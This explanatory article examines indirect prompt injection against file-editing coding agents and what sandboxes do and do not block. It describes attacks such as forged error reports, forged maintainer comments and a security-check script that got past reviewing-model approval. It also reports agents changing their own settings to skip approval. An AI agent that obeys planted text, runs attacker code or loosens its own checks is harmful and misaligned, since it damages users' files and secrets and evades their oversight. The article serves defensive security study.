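# Prompt injection against AI agents that edit files, and the limits of sandboxing

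## Agents that read untrusted text and change files

An AI agent that edits files is a large language model connected to tools, typically one that reads files, one that writes them and one that runs commands. The model alone can only take in and produce text, but with these tools it can open a software project, find out why a test fails, correct the code and run the test again. Programmers now hand much of their work to agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

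Much of what these agents read is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written. For example, a project downloaded from the internet contains documentation, code and comments by people the user has never met. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions in text they expect an agent to read, and the model sometimes follows them as though its user had typed them. A common precaution is a sandbox, in which software outside the model limits the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. Many sandboxes let the agent write only inside the project's folder. This prevents many of the worst results, but the agent can still write something harmful in that folder, and other programs and people will use those files after the agent has finished.

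### One turn of the loop

The model edits files only through the software around it, known as the harness, which supplies the model with text, carries out its requests and applies permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, from the point of view of an engineer who builds it.

A turn starts when the user types a request. The harness then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex, this includes general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the sandbox and the writable folders, standing instructions from several sources, the name of the current folder and finally the request. Most of these items have a role that indicates how much weight the model should give them. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

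The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or outputs a tool call. A tool call contains a tool's name and its arguments, such as the file-reading tool and a file's location. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the end of the context and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of calls.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) expresses the same step in symbols. Given a context *ctx*, the model proposes (*t*, **a**), a tool *t* with arguments **a**. The harness executes the proposal and appends the resulting observation *o* to the context, so the next query uses *ctx* · *o*. The paper sorts tools by effect into reading, writing and executing. Executing, which means running a command, is the broadest category because an unrestricted command can read secrets, install software, reach the network or rewrite the project's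 history, all with the user's privileges.

Because the context accumulates, a page the agent reads at the third step is still in the model's input at the thirtieth. It stays there into the user's next turn, at least until the harness condenses a conversation that has grown too long. An instruction planted in that page therefore has many chances to take effect, even after the agent has moved on to a different part of the job.

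An agent ends its turn with a message, but Bolin points out that the primary output is often the code the agent has written or edited on the user's machine. The message might describe a repaired test in a sentence or two, while the changed files stay on the disk.

### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" is older than agents that edit files. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the day after Riley Goodside showed that when a sentence submitted for translation contained an instruction to do something else, GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, would follow the instruction instead of translating it. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. The resemblance is close because in both cases a program joins trusted instructions and someone else's data into one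 string.

Goodside's demonstration was a direct prompt injection, because the person typing was the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term for attacks by the system's main user, for instance to extract its hidden instructions or get around its restrictions.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could steer applications such as Bing's chatbot and code-completion tools without having access to them, by planting instructions in material that the model would retrieve while working. The paper called this indirect prompt injection. The user is honest, has asked for something reasonable and may never see the planted text. NIST observes that the user is often also the one harmed.

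For agents that edit files the indirect form matters most, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks it as the primary threat to coding tools. The agent's job consists largely of reading things its user did not write. Bouras and colleagues draw the line for a session that a developer starts: the request, the system prompt that the developer has configured and the developer's private settings are trusted, and everything that comes out of the project folder or from a command's output is untrusted. They list five places where planted text can enter:

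- the README, a project's introductory documentation page;
- an instruction file that the harness loads automatically;
- skill files, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task;
- comments in the source code;
- the output of commands, such as a test run.

All five reach the model in the same context as the developer's request.

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) considers three attackers who could plant such text: a malicious maintainer of the project, an outside contributor who submits a change, and someone who has taken over a dependency (other people's code that the project relies on). In the paper's scenario, the developer has already told the agent to trust the folder, as many developers do in practice, so some tool calls run without further approval.

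*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provides some evidence of how often attackers try this. Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for text that agents receive but the site does not display to human readers. In about 143 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes) and comments, they found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or roughly one per 3.3 million items. They also examined the READMEs of two million popular projects and found four attacks.

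Attacks through issues and READMEs put different people at risk. Anyone with an account can write an issue, and the project's own agents read it. Maintainers write the README, and the agents that read it belong to visitors, such as developers who download the project and run an agent on it. An attack through the README therefore requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's users, or someone who has gotten a change past the maintainers.

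The attack does happen, but by this count it is rare. The count is probably too low, though it is hard to tell by how much. It includes only hidden text and, for project documentation, only READMEs, so it would have missed visible instructions on other pages.

Rare attacks can still work once an agent has read them. Bouras and colleagues gave agents small Python projects, each with one bug to repair and one planted instruction to do something the repair did not need. With no restriction on the tools, the agents carried out the planted instruction in 47 of 75 runs. The study used a single model, Qwen3.5-flash, and deliberately strong planted text, so this is a poor estimate for agents in general. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from GitHub against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

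### The sandbox and what lies outside it

The workspace is the folder a sandboxed agent is allowed to write to. The host is the rest of the user's computer, including the programs that will open the workspace later. A handoff happens when something outside the sandbox runs, loads or relies on a file the agent wrote.

Products differ in how much of the agent they sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the agent runs, while its file-editing tools work directly on the host under separate permission rules, according to *Choose a sandbox environment* in Anthropic's documentation. Other arrangements, such as a container or a virtual machine, enclose the whole agent. Codex has a gap similar to that of Claude Code's built-in sandbox, because its sandbox applies to its own command tool and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

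Even when an agent's commands have no network access, the harness has to reach the model, which usually runs on a company's servers. In *SABER* (2026), a test of how safely coding agents behave, the harness stays on the host and calls the model from there, while the agent's commands run in a container without a network connection. This keeps the tools from reaching anything outside, but the contents of every file the agent reads still go to the model's provider. Anthropic likewise says of its own product that isolation does not change what the harness sends to the model.

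*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports an experiment that shows a limit of sandboxing. A sandbox around the agent's commands blocked 18 of the attacks, including attempts to write outside the workspace. All eight handoff attacks succeeded, even though the sandbox enforced its rules correctly. In these attacks, the agent only had to leave a file in the workspace, and the harm came later, when the developer ran that file outside the sandbox.

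### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally distinguishes three properties that an attacker can damage, and NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004) defines the loss of each. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches someone who has no right to it, integrity when someone modifies or destroys information without authorization, and availability when people cannot access the information or use the system.

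A hijacked agent can threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. It can read a password file and send the contents away, insert a flaw into a program, or delete the only copy of a week's work, which damages both integrity and availability. NIST also describes planted text that gives a model a long, pointless task, which keeps it from helping the user.

Cutting off an agent's network access mainly protects confidentiality, because an agent that has read a password then has no direct way to send it to the attacker. Confining the agent's writes to its workspace protects the integrity of files elsewhere. NVIDIA treats this second restriction as mandatory because a user's home folder contains files that run automatically whenever a terminal opens, and an agent that could alter one of them could run code outside the sandbox.

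The same guidance lets the agent read and write freely inside the workspace, with an exception for configuration files. The agent needs this access because the user asked it to change the project. Anthropic therefore warns that code in any writable project folder can be modified.

In an example from Bouras and colleagues, an attacker plants a message in a test's output to get the agent to replace a signing key, the secret a program uses to confirm that its users' logins are genuine, with a value the attacker knows. The key is in an ordinary source file that a repair might well change. Rules against dangerous locations or commands therefore wouldn't block the edit, and the permission the agent needs for repairs also covers it.

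NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes the risk of output that an attacker has manipulated, and treats it as the user's responsibility. That is defensible for a document about sandboxes, but a user can follow all of the advice and still receive files that an attacker has manipulated.

### A failing test in a downloaded project

Suppose a developer has downloaded a small open-source date library. One of its tests fails because a function that should list every day in a period leaves out the last one. The developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent can write only in the project folder, and its tools have no network access. The project's documentation includes a page the developer has never opened, where somebody has added a passage addressed to any AI agent that reads it.

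The harness sends the model the request, the standing instructions and the list of tools. The model calls a tool to run the test, and the harness runs it and returns the error. The model then uses tools to read the source file and, after that, the documentation page that describes how the function should behave. The harness returns the whole page. The planted passage is now in the context, a few thousand words after the developer's request, even though no one has been careless or broken a rule.

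The model may ignore the passage and fix the function. If it follows the passage, the sandbox will block changes to the developer's other files and contact with outside servers, but it will let the agent create, alter or delete ordinary files in the project folder.

The developer may not notice the attack, because a hijacked agent can still complete its assigned task. In 75 unrestricted runs by Bouras and colleagues, agents completed the repair in 72 and carried out the planted action in 47, so at least 44 runs ended with both a working repair and a successful attack.

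In the example, too, the test passes. The agent reports the repair and the turn ends. The project folder is still on the developer's computer, and five users will come to it next:

- **The editor**, the program in which the developer reads and changes code, opens the folder and loads the settings that it finds there.
- **Version control**, the software that records each successive state of the project, stores the changed files and keeps settings and scripts of its own inside the folder.
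- **The next agent session** starts with an empty conversation and loads whatever instruction files the folder contains.
- **A reviewer**, who may be the developer or a colleague, reads the change and the agent's account of it and decides whether to accept them.
- **The build server**, a separate machine that tests and packages the project, runs the code, often with access to passwords and keys that the agent never had.

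## How planted text takes control of an agent

The passage in the date library's documentation can do harm only if it leads the model to output a tool call and the harness runs that call. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a fault in the harness, because the developer has already given the agent permission to change the project and run its tests. The attacker only has to influence how the agent uses that permission.

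### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy (1988) described the same problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a case from a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also contained the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved optional debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

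The compiler had worked as designed. It had permissions from both the user who ran it and the operators who had installed it, but when it opened a file, it could not indicate which of them it was acting for. The operating system checked only that the compiler was allowed to write to the folder.

A coding agent is in a similar position. The stranger who added the passage to the documentation has no right to change anything on the developer's computer. But if the agent edits a file because of that passage, the operating system checks only whether the agent has permission to write in that folder, which it does. Tenet Security, which demonstrated such an attack in 2026, stressed that the agent was authorized to take every action in the chain, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. Hardy's compiler at least took the file name from the user in one known place, where a programmer could have added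 a check. An agent reads thousands of words from many sources, and any of them may affect its next step.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has published many attacks on agents, calls the most harmful pattern the "AI Kill Chain". According to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, the chain starts with a prompt injection, which turns the agent into a confused deputy, and ends with a tool call that runs automatically. Many products instead ask a person to confirm each call, which gives that person a chance to stop the attack.

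### Where the text comes from

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of how planted text reaches a model. An attacker could leave text on a public page or in a code repository for an application to retrieve, or send it directly, for instance in an email that an assistant would process. The attacker could also trick users into pasting the text themselves, or plant a short passage that made the model fetch a longer one. The researchers argued that retrieved text can act much like program code, because it can determine which of an application's functions run. Most applications at the time had few functions worth taking over, but a coding agent can often run any command.

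Planted text can reach a file-editing agent most directly through the project folder. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) notes that developers import templates and ready-made coding rules for their agents, so the folder may contain text from strangers even when the developer started the project. Imported rules are especially useful to an attacker because the harness may load them as standing instructions.

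Dependencies bring in more text that the developer is unlikely to read. Many projects update their dependencies automatically, and some companies have an agent check each update for signs of an attack. In the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov point out that this check could trigger an attack, because it makes the agent read whatever the attacker has added.

Agents that work on a project's behalf read its issues and pull requests, sometimes without human supervision. CyberScoop reports that the security company Aikido found a way to inject instructions into Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, through GitHub's automation. Google fixed the flaw, but Aikido's researcher attributed it to the way most AI models work and called Gemini's problem "not an isolated case".

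Other text comes from outside the project. An agent may fetch a web page to learn how a function works, or query a monitoring service for recent errors.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary

The harness assigns each piece of text a role, which gives the model some information about where the text came from, but these roles don't work like permissions.

A language model receives the labels, the request and the documentation as one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is. Training can teach the model to give very little weight to commands in a tool's result, but nothing in the calculation prevents those commands from affecting the output. An operating system, by contrast, refuses to open a file for a program that lacks permission, whatever the file contains.

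Programmers largely solved SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection is named after, by sending the database a command with blanks in it and supplying the values separately, so the database never interprets the values as commands. Processors can similarly mark parts of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. Language models have no equivalent protection. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that the obvious substitutes all fail because an attacker can use them too. The attacker can copy the markers that a harness puts around untrusted text, or claim a high priority when the model ranks instructions by priority.

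A strict separation would also make a coding agent of little use, because the agent would ignore everything in the project's files that resembled an instruction. The date library's documentation describes what the function should return and how to run the tests, and the developer wants the agent to take both into account. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the request, and an attacker can try to mislead that judgment.

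Attackers can even forge the structure inside a tool's result. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes a study by researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Largosoft. When an agent retrieves a discussion from GitHub, punctuation separates each author's name from the text of the comment. A model infers this structure rather than applying strict rules as an ordinary program would, and the researchers found that it often accepted characters that only resembled the correct ones. Someone who could write a comment could therefore make part of it look like a separate comment by somebody else.

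### Requests that look like part of the job

The simplest planted instruction openly tells the agent to do something the user never asked for. In 2026, a maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added one that directed agents to delete code and tests. Khlaaf and Milanov report that Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but that other agents did not. Models have had a lot of training against commands that conflict this plainly with the user's request.

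Attackers can avoid conflicting with the user's request by giving the agent false information. In one attack that The Hacker News describes, a developer asks an agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer has posted. The attacker posts a comment that appears to come from the maintainer and contains a harmful command. The agent can then propose running the command while following the developer's request exactly. In another attack it describes, a pull request contains a forged record of a safety check, and the agent recommends the change because it seems to have passed the check.

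Tenet Security's demonstration also depended on the agent trusting the apparent source of a message. Sentry collects error reports from running applications, and developers connect agents to it so the agents can look up and fix errors. Applications send reports using a credential that is public by design and often sits in a web page's code, so anyone who finds it can submit a false report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that Tenet formatted its reports to resemble Sentry's advice on fixing an error. When a developer asked for help with unresolved errors, the agent retrieved the false report and ran the recommended code with all the developer's privileges.

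Tenet reported a success rate of 85%, but it's unclear what this is a percentage of. Infosecurity Magazine gives the figure alongside tests on more than 100 real targets and names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the agents. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) attributes the 85% to controlled tests on Claude Code and treats the 100 or more agents as a separate finding. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) also reports 2,388 exposed organizations. "Exposed" here means that Tenet found credentials it could have used, and most of those organizations may never have received a false report.

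Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits when such attacks look common and easy. The route is still plausible, since it needs only a public credential and an agent that acts on error reports. Tenet also found that agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data. That instruction would have helped only if the agent had recognized the report as untrusted, but the report came through a tool the developer had deliberately connected.

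### Getting past approval

When the model outputs a tool call, the harness checks it against its permission rules and then runs it immediately, refuses it or holds it until somebody approves it. The calls that run immediately can be enough for an attack. Willison mentions several cases in which an agent that could write files without approval changed its own settings so that more dangerous tools no longer needed approval either.

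Asking the developer to approve each remaining call helps only if the prompt shows what is wrong. The Hacker News gives the example of Claude in Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser. Its prompt shows that the agent is about to click something on the page, but not what or why. Coding agents show more, including their reasons for running a command. In the case of the forged maintainer's comment, however, those reasons rest on the forgery, so the command looks like the maintainer's fix that the developer asked for.

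Developers also see many approval prompts. Anthropic has said that users approve 93% of them, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, and a careful user would approve most of it too, so this figure is weak evidence of carelessness. A better measure would be how often users refuse harmful requests. Khlaaf and Milanov expect them to do badly at this, citing research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends. They add that many people who now use these agents lack the expertise to recognize an attack.

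Claude Code and Codex can instead hand the decision to a reviewing model, which approves tool calls it classifies as safe and refers the rest to the user. Anthropic calls this Auto Mode and OpenAI calls it auto-review. Both companies offer it as a safer alternative to running everything without review, for jobs too long for a person to supervise step by step.

Khlaaf and Milanov tested both products in July 2026. They took a copy of geopy, an open-source library that looks up map coordinates, and added a harmful program, a script that started it and material to make the program look legitimate. The documentation recommended the script as a routine security check. They then asked the agent, in one short sentence, to perform security testing on the library. The agent found the recommendation, inspected the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them without asking the user.

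The attack worked on Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Khlaaf and Milanov wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and did not have to change it for the other models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. Khlaaf and Milanov succeeded many times but give no success rate, so their test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

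The review failed because the attacker had also written the files that the reviewing model relied on. A reviewing model checks for calls that are dangerous or out of place, and based on those files, running a security script during a security review appeared to be neither.

Khlaaf and Milanov see the result as a reason to reconsider using such agents for defensive security work. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, whose comments appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, disagrees. Mahammadli blames a particular arrangement, in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to stop it. Khlaaf and Milanov also advise against letting an agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted data, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Their experiment tested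 only the arrangement that Mahammadli criticizes, so it supports that advice better than it supports a general conclusion about AI in defense.

### Defenses in and around the model

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions and reward them for finishing the user's task without following those instructions. This training has made crude attacks much less effective, but it offers no guarantee, because the model generalizes from the examples and an attacker can look for attacks that the examples did not cover. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

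Input marking changes untrusted text before the model receives it. Microsoft uses a marking technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In one version, the harness puts a special character between the words of an untrusted document and tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. An attacker can't escape the mark by imitating the end of the document, because the mark runs through the whole text. But the defense works only if the model obeys the rule. Marking also does little against a false fact, such as a forged author's name, because the agent is supposed to use the document's contents as data.

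Classifiers are separate models that look for attacks. Some scan incoming text, and others review the agent's proposed actions. Auto Mode does both, so an attack succeeds only if its text gets past the scan and the resulting tool call gets past the review. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode turned on. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%.

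Two layers help most when they fail on different attacks. If each lets through 5% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 0.25% get past both. But their mistakes may well be related, because an attack written like ordinary documentation is hard for the scan to catch, and if it leads to an ordinary-looking command, it is hard for the review to catch too.

These defenses do much worse against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defense and revises the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

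Auto Mode became the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and the chart of the results shows an attack success rate of 0.00% for Opus 5. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes an attack later designed for this particular target. Starting from a request to summarize a website, the attack got the agent to run code in 60–80% of a small number of attempts.

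Both results can be correct. The 72 scenarios measured how Auto Mode handled a range of attacks prepared in advance, while Rehberger measured how it handled one attack that a skilled person kept working on. The scenarios are closer to what a developer faces when reading random projects, and Rehberger's result is more relevant to a company that someone has chosen as a target.

The measured success rates of zero are also uncertain. When none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. That limit is 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios if each counts as one trial, and 0.4% for the Trajectory Labs test if all 720 runs are independent. However, ten runs of the same scenario probably have a lot in common, and if only the 72 scenarios count as trials, the limit rises to about 4%.

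### Measured success rates

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July system card for Opus 5, the document that accompanied the model's release. On the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injection, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

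The difference between companies was larger. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust non-Anthropic model, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison of its own model with competitors' models, but an outside firm built the benchmark.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the same benchmark. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. That finding comes from a broader audit of the model's behavior and concerns people who misuse the model. It may still matter for prompt injection, because planted text often claims that somebody has approved the action.

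The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

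Digital Applied (2026) reports a more demanding test of coding agents from the card for Claude Fable 5. The test used adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario, and the attack success rate was 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero in its coding test, so the later test was probably harder. Rates from different cards are therefore a poor guide to progress unless the test stayed the same.

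### Repeated exposure

A low success rate for one attempt can still add up. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

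1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200, this gives about 63%. At 0.2%, the rate for Opus 5 on a single attempt, 200 attempts give about 33%, and an attacker would need roughly 350 for an even chance of success. The number of attempts needed for an even chance is about 0.7 divided by *p*, so reducing *p* to a tenth of its value means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts.

Published tests let us check the formula against actual results. The figures for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and cover attacks that Gray Swan rated very strong.

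| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row, and the gap is much wider at 100 and 200 attempts than at 10 or 15, probably because *p* differs between situations. If an attack never works in half of projects and works on 1% of attempts in the other half, the average is 0.5%, for which the formula predicts 63% after 200 attempts. But after 200 attempts the attack still never works in the first half and has succeeded in about 87% of the second, so the true figure is about 43%. Similarly, if Opus 4.6 was immune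 in a fifth of the scenarios, no number of attempts could have taken the measured rate above 80%.

Other departures from independence favor the attacker. Someone who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so *p* rises over time. An attack that works once tends to work again on the same model, and many developers use the same few models. The number of victims can then be much larger than it would be if each agent's response were independent.

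The number *n* counts only the attacks that an agent reads, and most of what an agent reads contains no attack. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a single developer's agent may go for years without reading one there. An attacker who gets a passage into a popular library has much better odds. If 1,000 developers' agents read the passage and each has an independent 0.2% chance of following it, the expected number of hijacked agents is two, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

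## What a sandbox blocks, and how

If the defenses in and around the model fail to stop an agent from acting on a planted passage, the damage depends on what the operating system lets the agent's commands reach.

### Limits in the operating system

A running program, or process, can open a file or contact a server only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny the request. A sandbox gives the kernel extra rules for these requests. The rules concern files, addresses and types of request, so the persuasiveness of the planted passage doesn't affect them. If a command from the date library's agent tries to change a file in the developer's home folder, the kernel blocks it, even if the model and a reviewing model both classified the command as reasonable.

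The harness applies its permission rules before a command starts, while the operating system enforces the sandbox by restricting the process as it runs. Anthropic notes that the sandbox therefore still works when an approved command does more than its name suggests.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the Codex harness starts each command under a Seatbelt profile, a set of rules that matches the mode the user has chosen.

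Linux has several features that each do part of the same job. Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command inside namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as a file system where the workspace is writable and everything else is read-only. Claude Code also gives commands a network namespace with no outside connection. Landlock lets a process permanently give up some of its access to files, and Codex can fall back on it where the usual method is unavailable.

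Seccomp filters the types of request that a process can make to the kernel. It can stop a sandboxed command from getting help from a program outside the sandbox. Programs on the same computer often communicate through channels called Unix sockets, and some of these programs are powerful. Anthropic warns that a command with access to the socket of Docker, a widely used container tool, effectively has access to the whole host. Docker would be another confused deputy, using its own permissions to carry out a request from inside the sandbox. Claude Code can block these sockets on Linux with a seccomp filter, but installing the filter is optional.

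### Why child processes inherit the limits

A command to run the date library's tests might start a test runner, which starts a script, which starts a download tool. The harness receives the first command but may not detect the rest. NVIDIA notes that attackers often exploit this by calling a restricted tool through an approved one.

Some harnesses let users add hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments and can inspect and block a tool call. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes this check in Codex as a guardrail and not a complete boundary, because the agent can often do the same work through another tool.

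Limits in the kernel close this gap because each new process inherits the restrictions of the process that started it and cannot remove them. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that every Codex command starts in the sandbox and all its descendants stay there. In the example, the download tool could not reach the network, however many programs stood between it and the harness.

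### Why deny by default is stronger

A sandbox can block a list of actions and allow all others, or allow a list of actions and block all others. Blocking by default is stronger because it also blocks actions the designer never thought of.

Wiesen, an engineer on Codex, learned this while building the Windows version. Windows had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt that suited a coding agent. The first prototype was meant to work without administrator rights, which ruled out the firewall, so it tried to block the usual routes to the network one by one. It set environment variables (named settings that programs receive when they start) so that common tools would send their traffic to a dead address. It also set up dummy programs to run in place of the usual remote-login tools.

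This stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and considered it too weak against hostile code. In the current version, Codex runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. Setup now needs an administrator's permission, but the block applies to whichever program an attacker uses.

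Even the prototype blocked file writes by default. It created a new identity for the sandbox and gave that identity permission to write in the workspace. Windows then allowed a write only if both the user and the sandbox's identity had permission, so sandboxed processes couldn't write to a folder that nobody had thought about.

A strict sandbox also blocks legitimate work. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs cannot connect from it, even to an address the user has allowed. Users therefore have a good reason to let certain commands run outside the sandbox, and an attacker can try to use the same exceptions.

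### Proxies and virtual machines

Cutting off the network completely is the simplest limit, but many jobs need some access, such as to download a dependency. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy that runs on the user's computer outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each requested server against lists of allowed and forbidden servers. By default it does not inspect encrypted traffic, so data can still leave through an allowed server.

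The proxy can also keep secrets away from the agent. With an optional setting, a command receives a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the proxy inserts the key only in requests to servers the user has approved. On macOS, this works for keys in environment variables, but if a key is stored in a file, Claude Code blocks access to the file.

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers all depend on the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let a process escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the virtualization software to reach the host. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among its options, but rates the effort to set it up as high.

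OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine. Wiesen explains that Codex needs to work directly on the user's files with the user's tools, and that Windows Home does not include the feature. Sharing the project folder with a virtual machine would partly solve the first problem, but it would also let the agent leave files there for programs on the host.

Both companies also run agents on their own servers, where they can separate the agent from secrets more easily. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has provided. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and by default the agent works offline. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that checks what the agent is trying to do, such as which branch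 it is pushing to, before attaching the real credential.

### Codex and Claude Code

The two products have similar documented limits but different defaults. The table describes local use, based on OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026 and Anthropic's from October 2026. Tool servers are programs that give an agent extra tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

| | Codex | Claude Code |
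|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Native Windows | Has a sandbox | Runs commands without one |
| Where commands can write | Workspace and temporary folders | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
| What commands can read | Almost everything | Almost everything, including credential files |
| Network access for commands | Off | Through the proxy, with no servers allowed at first |
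| Sandbox cannot do its job | Codex refuses rules it cannot enforce | Commands run without a sandbox unless the user or an administrator has forbidden this |
| Built-in file tools | Within the sandbox's limits | Outside, under permission rules |
| Tool servers | Outside, with their own controls | Outside, with the user's full access |
| Hooks | Need the user's review and trust first | Outside, with the user's full access |

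Default settings matter a lot because many people never change them. A Claude Code user who has not turned on the sandbox relies only on permission rules and approval. Codex sandboxes commands by default and suggests a read-only mode for folders without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to undo.

Both products restrict writing much more than reading. They allow reads by default and block exceptions, which is the weaker kind of policy. Developers' tools need files from many parts of the computer, so a strict limit on reads would interfere with them, but the default also lets a hijacked command open the developer's login keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so users have to name them. Users can also choose tighter rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example that blocks access to the whole disk except the workspace and the folders that common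 tools need, and Claude Code has a setting that blocks most reads outside the working folders.

Turning on network access for Codex's commands gives them unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature that limits it to chosen servers. Codex can search the web even when its commands are offline. By default, it searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted text but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

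OpenAI (2026) describes stricter rules for its own staff. Administrators require Codex to stay in a sandboxed mode. They allow some servers, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Some common commands, such as one that lists pull requests, can still run outside the sandbox without approval.

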